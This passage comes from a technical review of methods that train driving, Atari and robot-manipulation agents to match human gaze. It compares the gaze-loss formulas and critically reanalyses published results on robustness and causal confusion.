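CGL = Σ gᵢⱼ ln[(gᵢⱼ + ε) / (f′ᵢⱼ + ε)]

where *g* is the gaze heatmap, the sum runs over all positions, and ε is a tiny constant (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶) that prevents division by zero. For an agent that copies demonstrations, the total loss is

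L = (1 − α)(−ln π(a|s)) + α CGL

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy assigns to the demonstrator's action, and α plays the role of λ. Saran and colleagues also add the same term to a network that learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations. Gaze then influences the reward function, which is used to train the policy.

Apart from ε, this is the standard loss applied to a different map. It heavily penalises a network that misses somewhere the demonstrator looked. Saran and colleagues write that it has no penalty for activity where the demonstrator did not look, which is true of the individual terms in the sum but not of the loss as a whole. The softmax makes attention sum to one across all places, and the gradient at a place with no gaze is S − 0. Training therefore reduces attention to a pedestrian nobody looked at, and pushes harder the more attention the pedestrian gets. The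 loss reaches zero only when the two maps are identical. It still penalises covert attention, though less than the loss in the opposite direction would.

### The fixation-attention intersection loss

Koorathota and colleagues trained vision transformers to predict whether a human driver was about to turn left or right, so their network predicts decisions and does not drive. Their penalty depends on the overlap between attention and gaze, averaged over every head in every layer:

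I = (1 / LA) Σ a₍ₗ,ₕ₎ · f

L_INT = 1 / sigmoid(I)

L_FAX = (1 − λ) L_BCE + λ L_INT

The network has *L* layers with *A* heads each. The attention map of head *h* in layer *l* is a₍ₗ,ₕ₎, and *f* is the fixation map on the same patches. The dot means multiplying the two maps patch by patch and adding up the results. L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a choice between two classes. The tested values of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1, and at 1 the network would learn nothing about turning.

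The sigmoid keeps the penalty on a similar scale to L_BCE. The penalty, 1/sigmoid(I), equals 1 + e⁻ᴵ, so it falls from 2 when the overlap I is 0 to about 1.37 when the overlap is 1.

A network maximises a dot product with the fixation map by putting all its attention on the single patch with the highest value, rather than by matching the map. It can therefore do best on this loss while completely ignoring the second most-fixated place. That seems a weakness in driving, where people check several things before a turn. The weak penalty and the classification loss may keep the network from putting all its attention on one patch.

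### GABRIL's regulariser

GABRIL, the method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, also works on convolutional networks. It takes the absolute values of the last convolutional layer's output, averages them over the channels, applies a softmax, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The penalty for one image is the average squared difference between this map *A* and the gaze mask *g*:

L_GP = (1/M) Σⱼ (Aⱼ − gⱼ)²

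*M* is the number of pixels. The total loss is L_BC + λ L_GP, where L_BC measures errors in copying the demonstrator's actions. The mask includes gaze from later frames as well as earlier ones, which is possible because the recording is complete before training starts.

GABRIL uses squared error, which penalizes too much and too little attention equally, so it explicitly discourages activity where people did not look. The penalty also never becomes very large, even when the network completely misses a place where people fixated.

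Banayeeanzade and colleagues scale the mask so that its highest value is 1, whereas the softmax makes the values in the network's map add up to 1. The two maps therefore can't match unless people looked at just one place. As a side effect, the network gets closest to the mask by making its own map sharper than the mask.

The next table applies all the penalties to the four patches with *G* = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The GABRIL calculation divides *G* by its peak to get a mask of (1, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14) and leaves out the enlargement step.

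| Attention map | KL(G‖S) | KL(S‖G) | Intersection penalty | GABRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.446 | 0.430 | 1.78 | 0.149 |
| (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.047 | 0.050 | 1.65 | 0.051 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.024 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.357 | 1.50 | 0.015 |

All four penalties favor more attention to the car, but they differ in the last row, where the network attends only to the car. The intersection penalty and GABRIL both give this network a lower penalty than one that copies the driver's gaze exactly. The standard loss rules it out, while the coverage-based loss gives it a penalty of about 9.9 because of ε.

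Banayeeanzade and colleagues also offer a proof that learning gaze can prevent causal confusion. They assume that the expert's gaze does not change when irrelevant features of the scene change, and that the network's internal representation of an image can be recovered exactly from the gaze mask. The action then depends only on the gaze, so irrelevant features can't affect it.

They acknowledge that neither assumption really holds. Experts get distracted, and a network that represented only where the expert looked would act badly. For example, a driver looks at a traffic light whether it is red or green, so a policy based only on gaze could not determine when to stop. The network has to represent more than gaze, and the proof does not cover the rest of what it represents. The proof does clearly state the ideal that the penalty is meant to approach.

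### Which layer and which query

A transformer has many sets of attention weights, so researchers have to choose which to supervise. Pani and Yang supervise the last layer that combines vision and language because, they argue, its features are the most developed and the part of the policy that generates movements uses them. When they supervised the average over all the layers instead, most of the gain in success disappeared.

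Koorathota and colleagues supervise every layer and found that overlap with human fixations declined after the fifth of their network's 12 layers. This does not contradict Pani and Yang, because the networks and tasks were different and the layers where attention already resembles gaze may not be the ones where supervision helps most. But there is no agreement on which layers the penalty should apply to.

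The choice of query matters as much as the choice of layer. The instruction "put the cup on the plate" has several tokens, each with its own query. Pani and Yang use a learned projection to combine them into one query vector, and *S* is the attention from this vector to the patches.

This makes *S* easy to compare with gaze, but it is unclear how *S* relates to the robot's movements. In their policy, the tokens that produce movements have their own queries and can attend to any patch. If the combined query is used only to compute *S*, then *S* does not itself carry information to the action. The penalty can still affect the action indirectly by changing the patches' keys and the features they are computed from. But training could also reduce the penalty partly by adjusting the projection, which would make *S* match human gaze more closely without changing what the robot does.

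Convolutional networks have a similar problem. A strong response in the last convolutional layer suggests that the network detected a feature at that location, but later layers determine whether that feature affects the output.

### How strongly and for how long

Published values of λ vary by orders of magnitude. Pani and Yang tried 0.001, 0.01 and 10, as did Pani and colleagues. In both studies, 0.001 worked best, 0.01 gave about the same success as using no gaze, and 10 gave much less. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used 10 for Atari games and 0.0001 for driving.

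These values are hard to compare because λ multiplies penalties with different scales, and those penalties are weighed against different action losses. A squared error averaged over thousands of pixels is usually tiny, so it needs a large multiplier to have any effect. The robot results are more informative because only λ changed. A tenfold increase eliminated the benefit, so applying the method to a new task will probably require a search for the right value.

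Researchers also decide which frames get the penalty. In two games, Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained on all the demonstrated actions but applied the penalty to only some frames. They report reasonable performance with gaze for 20% of the data. This would let developers add a small amount of gaze data to a large existing collection of demonstrations.

The robot policies are trained with the penalty throughout, but it can also be applied only at the start of training, as in AEGIS.

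### The AEGIS policy network

Zhuang and colleagues give their agent three consecutive segmentation images, so that it can tell how things are moving. A shallow convolutional network reduces each side of the image by a factor of 16. If the image is *h* pixels high and *w* wide, this leaves n = (h/16) × (w/16) tokens. One self-attention layer computes queries, keys and values from the tokens and produces the output *MV*, where *M* is the matrix of attention weights. The output for all *n* tokens then goes to two small networks. One chooses how hard to brake or accelerate, and the other estimates the time to collision:

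time to collision = distance / (own speed − other vehicle's speed)

with the result limited to between 0 and 5 seconds. The full loss is

L_total = L_π + α L_KL + β L_MSE

L_π is the ordinary loss of the reinforcement learning method. L_KL is the KL divergence between the agent's attention and the predicted human gaze map, and L_MSE is the squared error in the estimated time to collision. Zhuang and colleagues set α to 0.05 throughout. They set β to 0.1 for following a car and turning left, and to 0 for the scenarios with hidden pedestrians and vehicles. The equation does not show the direction of the KL divergence.

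Estimating the time to collision should teach the agent to attend to other vehicles. The comparison agent without gaze has the same network and lacks only the KL term, so this task can't explain a difference between the two. The task also apparently did not stop the comparison agent from acting on the sidewalk.

A standard transformer adds the output of self-attention to each token's existing vector. AEGIS, as Zhuang and colleagues describe it, passes on only that output, *MV*, so attention matters more in this respect. If no token gives any weight to a patch, the agent loses whatever that patch's token held, although neighbouring tokens may contain some of it because convolution mixes nearby parts of the image.

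The paper describes *M* in two incompatible ways. In one place it is a map of h/16 × w/16 numbers, one per patch, the form needed for comparison with gaze. In another it is an *n* × *n* matrix, with one number for each pair of patches. The paper does not explain how the matrix becomes the map.

The natural way to get one attention value per patch is to average the rows of the attention matrix, which gives the average attention each patch receives from all patches, including itself. Koorathota and colleagues do essentially this for each head. Averaging within each row would be useless, because every row sums to one and each of the n patches would get exactly 1/n.

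Very different attention patterns can have the same average row, however. If an image has only two patches and each attends entirely to itself, the patches exchange no information, and the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5). If each patch instead divides its attention equally, their information mixes completely, but the average is still (0.5, 0.5). A penalty on the average could not distinguish these cases. The simple gradient S − G also applies to a single row, not to an average. With averaged rows, one token's attention can move away from the gaze map while another's moves toward it, as long as the average improves. So if AEGIS uses an average, a close match with gaze only loosely constrains how information moves through the network.

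Zhuang and colleagues apply the gaze penalty only briefly, for the first 500 steps of reinforcement learning, so that the agent can refine its attention afterwards. In the car-following and left-turn tasks, the agent learns from a memory of up to 38,400 past steps. If a step means one action, 500 steps would fill about 1% of that memory.

A short penalty early in training is attractive because the agent, unlike the drivers, does not steer. A permanent penalty would keep pulling its attention toward things that people look at when steering. Early guidance could get the agent to notice the oncoming car before its attention settles on the sidewalk, and the reward alone might then keep its attention on the car.

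Once the penalty stops, nothing in the loss favours human-like attention for its own sake. If the sidewalk predicts the right moment as well as the car does, the agent can start attending to the sidewalk again. Any resemblance to human gaze in the finished agent must therefore have lasted through the rest of training without the penalty.

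## Driving and game-playing agents in unfamiliar settings

The fourth premise is that an agent trained on gaze bases its actions on the places its attention marks, and so is robust in new settings. A robust agent loses little performance when the setting changes, but it may still perform poorly. Suppose one agent completes 90% of its turns in the town where it trained and 60% in a new town, while another completes 50% in both. The second agent is more robust, even though the first drives better in both towns.

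A study that reports results only from the new setting can't separate the two, because the benefit of gaze there has two parts:

gain in the new setting = gain in the training setting + reduction in the loss

The loss is the agent's performance in the training setting minus its performance in the new one. Only a reduction in this loss is evidence of robustness. If gaze helps an agent complete 10 more turns out of every 100 in both the training town and the new one, it drives better but is no more robust.

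### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses an example to explain why a capable agent might fail. Two networks learn to drive by copying a person. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both copy the recordings accurately, but only the network with the covered dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network that can see the light has learned to brake when it is on.

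Copying the light works on recordings because a driver who starts braking usually continues for a while. Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains five stops, the driver brakes for 50 frames each time, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. A network that copies the light is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it is right 99% of the time. When the network drives the car itself, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes.

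The light is a good cue in the recordings because danger on the road makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the danger as a common cause of the braking and the light. Once the network is driving, the light stays off when a pedestrian is in the road, because nobody has braked.

A telltale sign of this problem is that an agent performs worse when given extra information. De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in Atari games by printing the player's previous action on the screen as a number. In Pong, a network given the number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than a network without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which networks given the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator's actions better than networks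 without them, but had about twice as many collisions.

De Haan and colleagues fix the problem by training a network that can act on any subset of the available variables. They then find the right subset by letting the network act or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. But *n* variables have 2ⁿ subsets, too many to search when the variables are the pixels of a camera image.

Gaze is a hint about which parts of the image matter, and it takes less effort to collect. A driver who is about to brake for a pedestrian will probably look at the pedestrian, not at the brake light on the dashboard. A gaze penalty would therefore shift the network's attention from the dashboard to the road, where it would have to find another cue.

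Gaze supervision can stop an agent from relying on a misleading cue only if the cue is in a part of the image where people don't look. An agent can also infer its previous action from how the view changes between frames, and then repeat it. Researchers call this the copycat problem, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that their method, GABRIL, is not designed to solve it.

An agent that learns by trial and error is less likely to rely on the brake light, because doing so would make it crash during training and lose reward. It can still learn to rely on a cue that works throughout the training town but nowhere else, as the driving agent apparently did with the sidewalk. AEGIS tests for this by moving agents to another town.

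### AEGIS in a new town

Zhuang and colleagues recorded their 1.2 million frames in virtual reality from 20 people, who on average were 24 years old and had held a licence for about five years. Everyone drove through six scenarios of about five minutes each.

In the car-following scenario, the agent has to stay close behind a car that travels at up to 8 metres per second and may brake suddenly. It was trained in a rural town with narrow roads and tested in a mountainous area with highways. In the left-turn scenario, the agent has to cross a stream of oncoming cars that don't give way. It was trained in a small town and tested in a town with bridges and a different kind of junction.

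Zhuang and colleagues compared the gaze-trained agent with two others. One was trained the same way but without the gaze penalty. The other, a cloned human policy, first learned to copy the participants' driving and then also trained on reward. The team trained five models of each kind from different random starting points. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent reached its destination without a collision, with the spread after the ± sign.

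| Scenario | Agent | Training town | New town | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | With gaze | 0.64 ± 0.33 | 0.62 ± 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Car following | Without gaze | 0.35 ± 0.43 | 0.18 ± 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Car following | Cloned human policy | 0.69 ± 0.36 | 0.46 ± 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Left turn | With gaze | 0.71 ± 0.21 | 0.65 ± 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Left turn | Without gaze | 0.71 ± 0.21 | 0.33 ± 0.36 | 0.38 |
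| Left turn | Cloned human policy | 0.73 ± 0.16 | 0.23 ± 0.22 | 0.50 |

In left turns, the agents with and without gaze were equally successful in the training town, so the whole 0.32 gain from gaze in the new town comes from a smaller drop in performance between towns. In car following, the gain in the new town was larger, at 0.44, but 0.29 of it was already present in the training town, so only 0.15 comes from a smaller drop.

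The cloned policy is a useful comparison because it also learned from people, but from their actions. It did slightly better than the gaze-trained agent in both training towns, but its performance fell much more in the new town. Learning where people looked therefore seems to have helped more in an unfamiliar town than learning what they did.

Gaze also made learning faster. The gaze-trained agent needed fewer episodes to match the highest reward reached by the agent without gaze, and its average reward at the end of training was higher in both scenarios. Faster learning could reduce training costs, but it doesn't necessarily make an agent more robust.

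### How much five models can show

The models behind these averages performed very differently from one another. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five models, as seems likely, then 0.62 ± 0.48 is close to the widest spread possible for success rates with that average. That would mean about three of the five gaze-trained models nearly always followed a car successfully in the new town, while the other two nearly always failed. A developer who trained only one model would have a fair chance of getting one that fails.

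With so few models and such wide spreads, the differences could be due to chance. Welch's *t*-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, can be applied to the published figures. For gaze against no gaze in the new town, it gives a *p*-value of about 0.15 in each scenario, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The gaze-trained agent's advantage over the cloned policy in left turns does meet the threshold, at about 0.03. These results are promising, but another five models could change them considerably.

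The left-turn result also depends on the two agents being equally good in the training town. Their published figures there are identical, even in their spreads. This may be a coincidence, but the paper's clearest evidence of robustness depends on those figures.

Another concern is that the choice of three input frames may favour the gaze-trained agent. Zhuang and colleagues also tried one frame and five, and chose three because it gave that agent its best results, apparently in the new towns. With one frame and five, the gaze-trained agent completed only 32% and 27% of left turns, no better than the agent without gaze did with three. They do not report how the other agents did with one frame or five.

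### Did attention cause the improvement?

In the new towns, the gaze-trained agent's attention correlated with predicted human gaze at 0.43 in car following, and the attention of the agent trained without gaze at 0.24. In left turns, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. The gaze penalty applied only during the first 500 training steps, so some of its effect on attention lasted after it ended. But the left-turn difference is small for a change that supposedly doubled the agent's success.

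A modest change in the whole attention map could still include an important shift toward cars. Zhuang and colleagues found that in left turns, cars received 33.5% of the gaze-trained agent's attention, compared with 22.0% for predicted human gaze and 14.6% for the cloned policy. That the agent attended to cars more than people were predicted to fits the idea that it learned from gaze to attend to cars early in training and the reward then strengthened the habit.

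Zhuang and colleagues also compared reward with similarity to human gaze across all 15 models in each scenario. Similarity accounted for 38% of the variation in reward for left turns (*p* = 0.015) and 13% for car following (*p* = 0.19). These figures combine models from all three training methods, so similarity and reward would be correlated even if gaze training raised each for a different reason.

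The claim that the agent without gaze relied on the sidewalk is based on its attention map and its failure in the new town. De Haan and colleagues' approach suggests testing this more directly by erasing the sidewalk from the image and checking whether the agent still turns at the same moment.

### Labelled images instead of camera images

The simulator gave the agents segmentation images with perfect labels instead of ordinary pictures of the road. A red car in sunshine and a grey car in rain look the same in such an image. Moving to a new town therefore changed the road layout and added a few new kinds of object, but it didn't expose the agents to the changes in colour, texture and lighting that cause many failures with real cameras.

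Zhuang and colleagues tested part of this gap by having another network label ordinary camera images, which introduced labeling errors. The gaze-trained agent completed 55% of left turns and 57% of car-following runs, compared with 14% and 17% for the agent without gaze. The gaze-trained agent's results were 10 and 5 percentage points lower than with perfect labels. The agent without gaze dropped 19 points in left turns but only one in car following, where its success rate was already low. The cloned policy dropped 29 points in car following and gained three in left turns.

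These figures show that the gaze-trained agent still performed best with imperfect labels. It is less clear whether gaze reduced the damage from the errors, since the agent did not have the smallest drop in performance in either scenario.

### Pedestrians behind parked cars

The remaining four scenarios come from an existing benchmark in which vehicles hide a pedestrian or another car. Agents were trained on five versions of each scenario and tested on 20 others.

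Gaze made the most difference in a scene where the pedestrian is briefly visible before cars hide them. The gaze-trained agent succeeded in 66% of runs and the agent without gaze in 21%, with spreads of 13 and 5 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. In the other three scenes, gaze raised the success rate by 9 to 13 points. In one of those, nobody could see the pedestrian in advance, so the agent has to slow down as a precaution.

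We would expect this pattern if gaze teaches an agent to notice things, because noticing helps most when there is something to notice early. However, an agent trained on machine-made attention maps did almost as well. Zhuang and colleagues also don't report how well the agents did on the five training versions, so the gaze-trained agent could be better everywhere.

The gaze-trained agent roughly matched ReasonNet, an imitation system that ranked first on a public driving leaderboard and succeeded in 63% to 80% of runs. The comparison is uneven because ReasonNet had to interpret camera images and laser measurements, while the gaze-trained agent received perfect labels.

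### When the gaze-trained agent crashes

Zhuang and colleagues describe four failures of the gaze-trained agent. In one car-following run, it braked immediately but was already too close to the car in front. In one left turn, it saw a car approaching quickly and stopped without completing the turn. In another, it accelerated while a car was still leaving the junction, and the two collided. In these cases the agent seems to have found the relevant car but misjudged distance and speed. An agent can look in the right place and still respond badly, as the Ms. Pac-Man agent did when it attended to a ghost and ran into it.

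The other failure may come from training on human gaze. The agent avoided a collision on a straight road but then hit the lead car on a bend, while its attention stayed on the corner of the bend. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that it may have been anticipating oncoming traffic. It may instead have learned to look there from people, who look near the inside of a bend to steer. The agent doesn't steer, so this habit would have served no purpose and drawn its attention away from the car ahead. One crash isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

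### Early work with Atari games

Researchers tried gaze in games before they tried it in driving. For *AGIL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) recorded three amateurs playing eight Atari games for a total of 1,335 minutes. The game moved forward only while the player pressed a key, which gave players time to react. Adding predicted gaze to an imitation agent's input improved both its predictions of the players' actions and its play.

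A larger collection called Atari-HEAD followed, with 117 hours of play by four people across 20 games. Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani (2020) report in *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* that gaze raised imitation agents' scores by 115% on that collection. They added a switch that learns when to use gaze. In Breakout, the switch turned gaze on as the ball came toward the paddle and off as it moved away. Their agent used gaze in fewer than 40% of frames, yet scored higher than AGIL in five of six games and about the same in the sixth.

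Their results also show that how accurately an agent copies a player is a poor measure of how well it plays. In Breakout, Thammineni and colleagues' agent predicted the player's action 60% of the time, compared with 79% for an agent without gaze, but it scored 7.1 points while the other agent scored 1.8. One reason is that many actions don't matter, such as moving the paddle while the ball is flying away from it.

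Saran and colleagues were the first of these groups to look at causal confusion. Their coverage-based gaze loss raised the average score of ordinary imitation agents by 95% with 15 minutes of demonstrations and by 86% with 300 minutes. Agents that first learned a reward function gained 390%, but the standard error was 204 percentage points, and a few games with very low starting scores can dominate an average of percentages.

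Saran and colleagues tested for causal confusion by printing the previous action on the screen, as de Haan had done. This cut the average score of agents trained without gaze by 47.8%, and that of agents trained with gaze by 34.0%. So gaze reduced the harm from a misleading cue as well as raising scores, although most of the harm remained.

The trap favors gaze methods because Saran and colleagues added the text to existing recordings, so the players had never seen it and had no reason to look where it appears. In a real car, however, a driver sometimes glances at the dashboard.

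### GABRIL's results

Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeated the test with new recordings of 15 Atari games. They trained eight models per game for each method and had each model play 100 times, which gives more reliable averages than five models would. GABRIL's average gain over ordinary imitation was 13% on normal screens and 27% on screens that showed the previous action. The paper's headline figure of 179% instead compares GABRIL's gain with the gains of competing methods.

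The loss in each game can also be calculated from the published scores. Showing agents the previous action lowered the scores of ordinary imitation agents by an average of 30% and those of GABRIL agents by 22%. GABRIL's loss was smaller in 13 of the 15 games. If gaze made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur less than 1% of the time.

The benefit varied a lot between games. In Q*bert, the loss fell from 58% to 37%, and in Breakout from 26% to 4%. In Demon Attack, both kinds of agent lost more than 60%. In Phoenix and Up'n Down, GABRIL agents lost more than ordinary ones.

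Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested the coverage-based loss of Saran and colleagues, but it raised scores by only 1.4% on normal screens. Showing the previous action still lowered its agents' scores by about 30%, the same drop as for agents without gaze. The two groups used different recordings. Banayeeanzade and colleagues made their own because ordinary imitation performed poorly on an existing collection, possibly because its players were not good enough. If agents start from a low score, almost any help can produce a large percentage gain. That might explain why the two groups' gains differed, but it doesn't explain why the loss no longer protected agents against the misleading cue.

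OREO, a method that doesn't use gaze, hides whole objects at random during training so that the agent can't depend on any one of them. On normal screens it matched GABRIL's gain of 13%. When the screen showed the previous action, OREO gained 11% and GABRIL gained 27%. Combining the two methods gave gains of 22% on normal screens and 29% with the previous action shown. Gaze seems to help most when the agent has a specific misleading cue to ignore.

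For the smaller driving test, Banayeeanzade and colleagues collected 71 minutes of simulator driving on ten tasks they picked because causal confusion seemed likely. GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. The gains were similar, so GABRIL made the agent drive better without clearly making it more robust. The researchers trained only one model per method, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

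In a picture on the project page by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, a GABRIL agent turning left attends to oncoming cars and the traffic light ahead, while the ordinary agent attends to the lights at the side. They call the ordinary agent's behavior a clear sign of causal confusion, but this is only one picture. If gaze had corrected serious confusion, the gain should have been larger on the new routes than on the familiar ones.

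### Predicting a driver's next turn

The turn-prediction study by Koorathota and colleagues is relevant to claims about difficult conditions, although its network takes only a single frame as input and doesn't drive. They used 6,006 frames from virtual reality and 728 from real roads, and divided each set by visibility. Poor visibility meant dense fog in virtual reality and low contrast on real roads, for example from bad weather or darkness.

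The table gives the average accuracy of 12-layer networks over ten training runs.

| Frames | Visibility | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real roads | Poor | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Real roads | Good | 64.1% | 71.2% |
| Virtual reality | Poor | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Virtual reality | Good | 60.5% | 61.3% |

Koorathota and colleagues emphasise the gains in poor visibility, which were statistically significant in both sets. But the networks without gaze were already more accurate in poor visibility than in good, so there was no drop in accuracy for gaze to reduce. The training data also included both conditions, so neither was new to the network. The results show that gaze raised accuracy, but the experiment didn't test robustness.

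The real-road data was limited, with only 146 frames in each test set. The overall gain of 7.5 percentage points is about 11 more correct answers. A five-layer network without gaze got nearly half of that gain, and adding gaze to it didn't help.

Gaze may also have helped because people look where they are about to go, so a gaze map partly reveals the driver's decision. In virtual reality, a rule that guessed the side where the driver was looking was right 65% of the time, the same as the full network without gaze. Training on gaze could therefore teach the network about the driver's intentions without teaching it what in the scene the decision was based on.

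### An agent that misunderstood red lights

Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, studied errors that an existing imitation agent already made, rather than errors introduced for the experiment. The agent sometimes ignored red lights or stayed still after the light turned green. Sometimes it stopped correctly but then set off when the opposing traffic moved, even though its own light was still red.

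Blurring parts of the image showed which ones affected the agent's output. While the agent waited at a traffic light, the most influential area was the base of the light, which doesn't change colour. Blurring provides stronger evidence than an attention map because it measures the effect of changing the image.

Biswas and colleagues recorded about 70 minutes of driving by seven people in virtual reality. They then trained the agent further so that blurring the places people had looked at would affect it more than blurring other places. Each gaze map covered 15 seconds, long enough to include a glance at a traffic light well before the car moved off.

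The test had 36 routes in six towns, two of which the agent had not seen in training. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed times a multiplier between 0 and 1 that falls with each violation. An agent that completed half of a route with a multiplier of 0.2 would score 10 out of 100. The last column measures the overlap between the areas that influenced the agent and the areas people looked at.

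| Further training | Driving score | Overlap with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human and automated driving, without gaze | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| The same driving, with gaze | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Human driving only, with gaze | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Gaze only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Driving with artificial gaze | 10.76 | 0.13 |

Of the two agents trained on the same driving data, the one trained with gaze scored 1.8 points (23%) higher. Both drove poorly, and Biswas and colleagues don't report how much scores varied across repeated training runs. They also don't separate results for the two new towns from those for the four familiar ones, so the gain could be the same in new and familiar towns.

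The agent trained only on gaze had the most human-like pattern of influence but could barely drive, so relying on the same places as people is not enough to make an agent drive well. Biswas and colleagues think this agent may have forgotten much of what it knew because the new data was so limited.

Artificial gaze produced the best score. A simple program generated it by choosing objects from a ranked list that began with the car in front and pedestrians. The program had the exact position of every object, which would be impossible on a real road, and its targets included no wandering glances. *FocusDrive* (2026) takes a related approach to planning a car's route. Software marks the things that matter for driving in the training data, and people then review its selections. *FocusDrive* treats predicting where drivers look as a separate task.

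### Smaller losses and higher scores

Only some of these experiments allow a comparison of how much performance agents lose when conditions change. The table gives each loss as a share of the original performance, because an agent that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose. AEGIS is tested in a new town. The Atari agents are tested with their previous action shown on the screen, which measures resistance to a misleading cue more than performance in unfamiliar surroundings.

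| Experiment | Loss without gaze | Loss with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, left turns | 54% | 8% |
| AEGIS, car following | 49% | 3% |
| GABRIL, 15 Atari games | 30% | 22% |
| Coverage-based loss, 20 games, tested by Saran and colleagues | 48% | 34% |
| Coverage-based loss, 15 games, tested by Banayeeanzade and colleagues | 30% | 30% |

AEGIS has by far the largest reductions, but they are based on five models per method, whose results varied widely. GABRIL's reduction is much smaller but better established. The conflicting results for the coverage-based loss suggest that protection against a misleading cue depends on the form of the penalty or on the recordings, and that using gaze alone doesn't guarantee it.

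The other results show only better performance. They include AEGIS with hidden pedestrians, GABRIL's driving test, the turn predictions, the red-light agent, and AGIL and its successor with the switch. Some of those agents may also be more robust, but finding out would require their scores in both the familiar and the new setting, from enough trained models to tell whether a smaller drop in score was due to chance.

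## Robots that handle objects

A robot that handles objects often has to attend to something very small. If its camera image is divided into 256 patches, the button that opens a rice cooker might cover two or three of them, and a policy that spread its attention evenly would give the button about 1% of the weight. The fourth premise may well hold here, because a policy can easily miss the button, but a person about to press it will probably look at it.

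### From an instruction to a movement

A VLA policy combines a vision-language model, already trained on large collections of images and text, with a part that generates movements. Pani and Yang mainly used π0, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, and Pani and colleagues mainly used its successor, π0.5.

π0 takes as input visual tokens from each camera, tokens for the words of the instruction, and one token for the robot's joint angles and gripper position. Another set of tokens represents the movements that the policy is generating. The visual and language tokens attend only to one another, while the movement tokens can attend to all the others.

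The policy produces the next 50 movements together, by a method called flow matching. It starts with random numbers and turns them into movements in small steps. During training, the computer mixes a demonstrator's movement *A* with random noise *z*,

x = (1 − t) z + t A

where *t* is between 0 and 1. The network gets *x*, *t*, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict *A* − *z*, the direction from the noise to the movement. Suppose the demonstrator turned a joint by 0.8 and the noise is −0.4 (both invented numbers). The right prediction is 1.2. If the trained policy starts from −0.4, makes that prediction every time and takes eight equal steps, each step adds 0.15 and the last one arrives at 0.8.

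The action loss is the squared error in this prediction, so it gives the policy no direct guidance on where to look. *GuidedVLA* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the movement tokens' attention often spreads over irrelevant background. Some attention heads focus on the relevant regions, but which heads do so changes from scene to scene.

### Recording gaze on the robot's own cameras

Gaze recorded with a headset or glasses usually shows where someone looked in their own view, which differs from the robot's camera images. To collect the GazeAct dataset, Pani and colleagues had people control a two-armed robot while watching video from one of its cameras on a screen. The operators could switch between a fixed camera above the table and a camera on each wrist. An eye tracker, sampling 300 times a second, recorded where they looked on the screen, so each gaze point was already a position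 in one of the robot's images.

Twenty people each demonstrated 40 tasks 15 times, giving 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each, or roughly 100 hours. The tasks come from homes, hospitals, kitchens, laboratories and sports, and include putting a red pill in a pill case and moving a tennis ball between containers.

This setup may also reduce a problem with the tea-makers, who could turn a tap by touch without looking at it. Someone working through a screen probably gets less information from touch and has to look more, so their gaze should capture more of what the robot needs.

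The policy receives all three camera views, but the operator looks at only one at a time. Pani and colleagues therefore transfer each gaze point to the other two. They use depth measurements to locate the point in three-dimensional space and calculate where it should appear in each of those views, then refine the position by matching nearby visual details. In 300 hand-checked frames, the transferred point was off by an average of 1.36 patches, compared with 2.57 without matching.

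An error of 1.36 patches hardly matters for a bowl, but for a button two patches wide it could put the peak of the heatmap on the wrong thing. The transfer also fails for 29% of right-wrist targets and 21% of left-wrist targets, for example when something blocks the view. In those cases the method replaces human gaze with a blob at the centre of the image, which may be a tolerable guess for a camera that points at the gripper.

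### Eighteen tasks on a real robot

Pani and colleagues trained π0.5 with and without the gaze penalty on the same demonstrations, then ran each version 100 times on each of 18 tasks. Average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and all 18 tasks improved. If the gaze penalty made no difference, all 18 would improve in fewer than one in 100,000 such experiments.

The 3,600 trials leave little doubt that the gaze-trained policies were better than the ones they were compared with. But Pani and colleagues give only one result per task and method, so we can't tell how much success would vary if they repeated the training, and it varied enormously with AEGIS.

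The same penalty also helped OpenVLA, an older policy with a different design from π0.5, raising its average success rate on six of the tasks from 45.2% to 55.7%.

The results of Pani and colleagues only loosely support their claim that gaze helps most when a task depends on small objects, points of contact or target regions. Gaze added 16 percentage points for opening the rice cooker and 13 for placing the pill, as expected. But it added the most, 25 points, for putting a cup on a plate, and 14 for moving a book to a shelf. It added only 3 points for hitting a nail with a hammer and 4 for placing a test tube on a stand, although both have small targets. The robot may fail at those two tasks mostly because they require precise movements, which better attention would not provide.

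### When the scene changes

In half the trials, Pani and colleagues kept the instruction the same but altered the scene. In the cup task, for instance, they might move the cup and plate, change the appearance of nearby objects, or add objects that were new to the policy.

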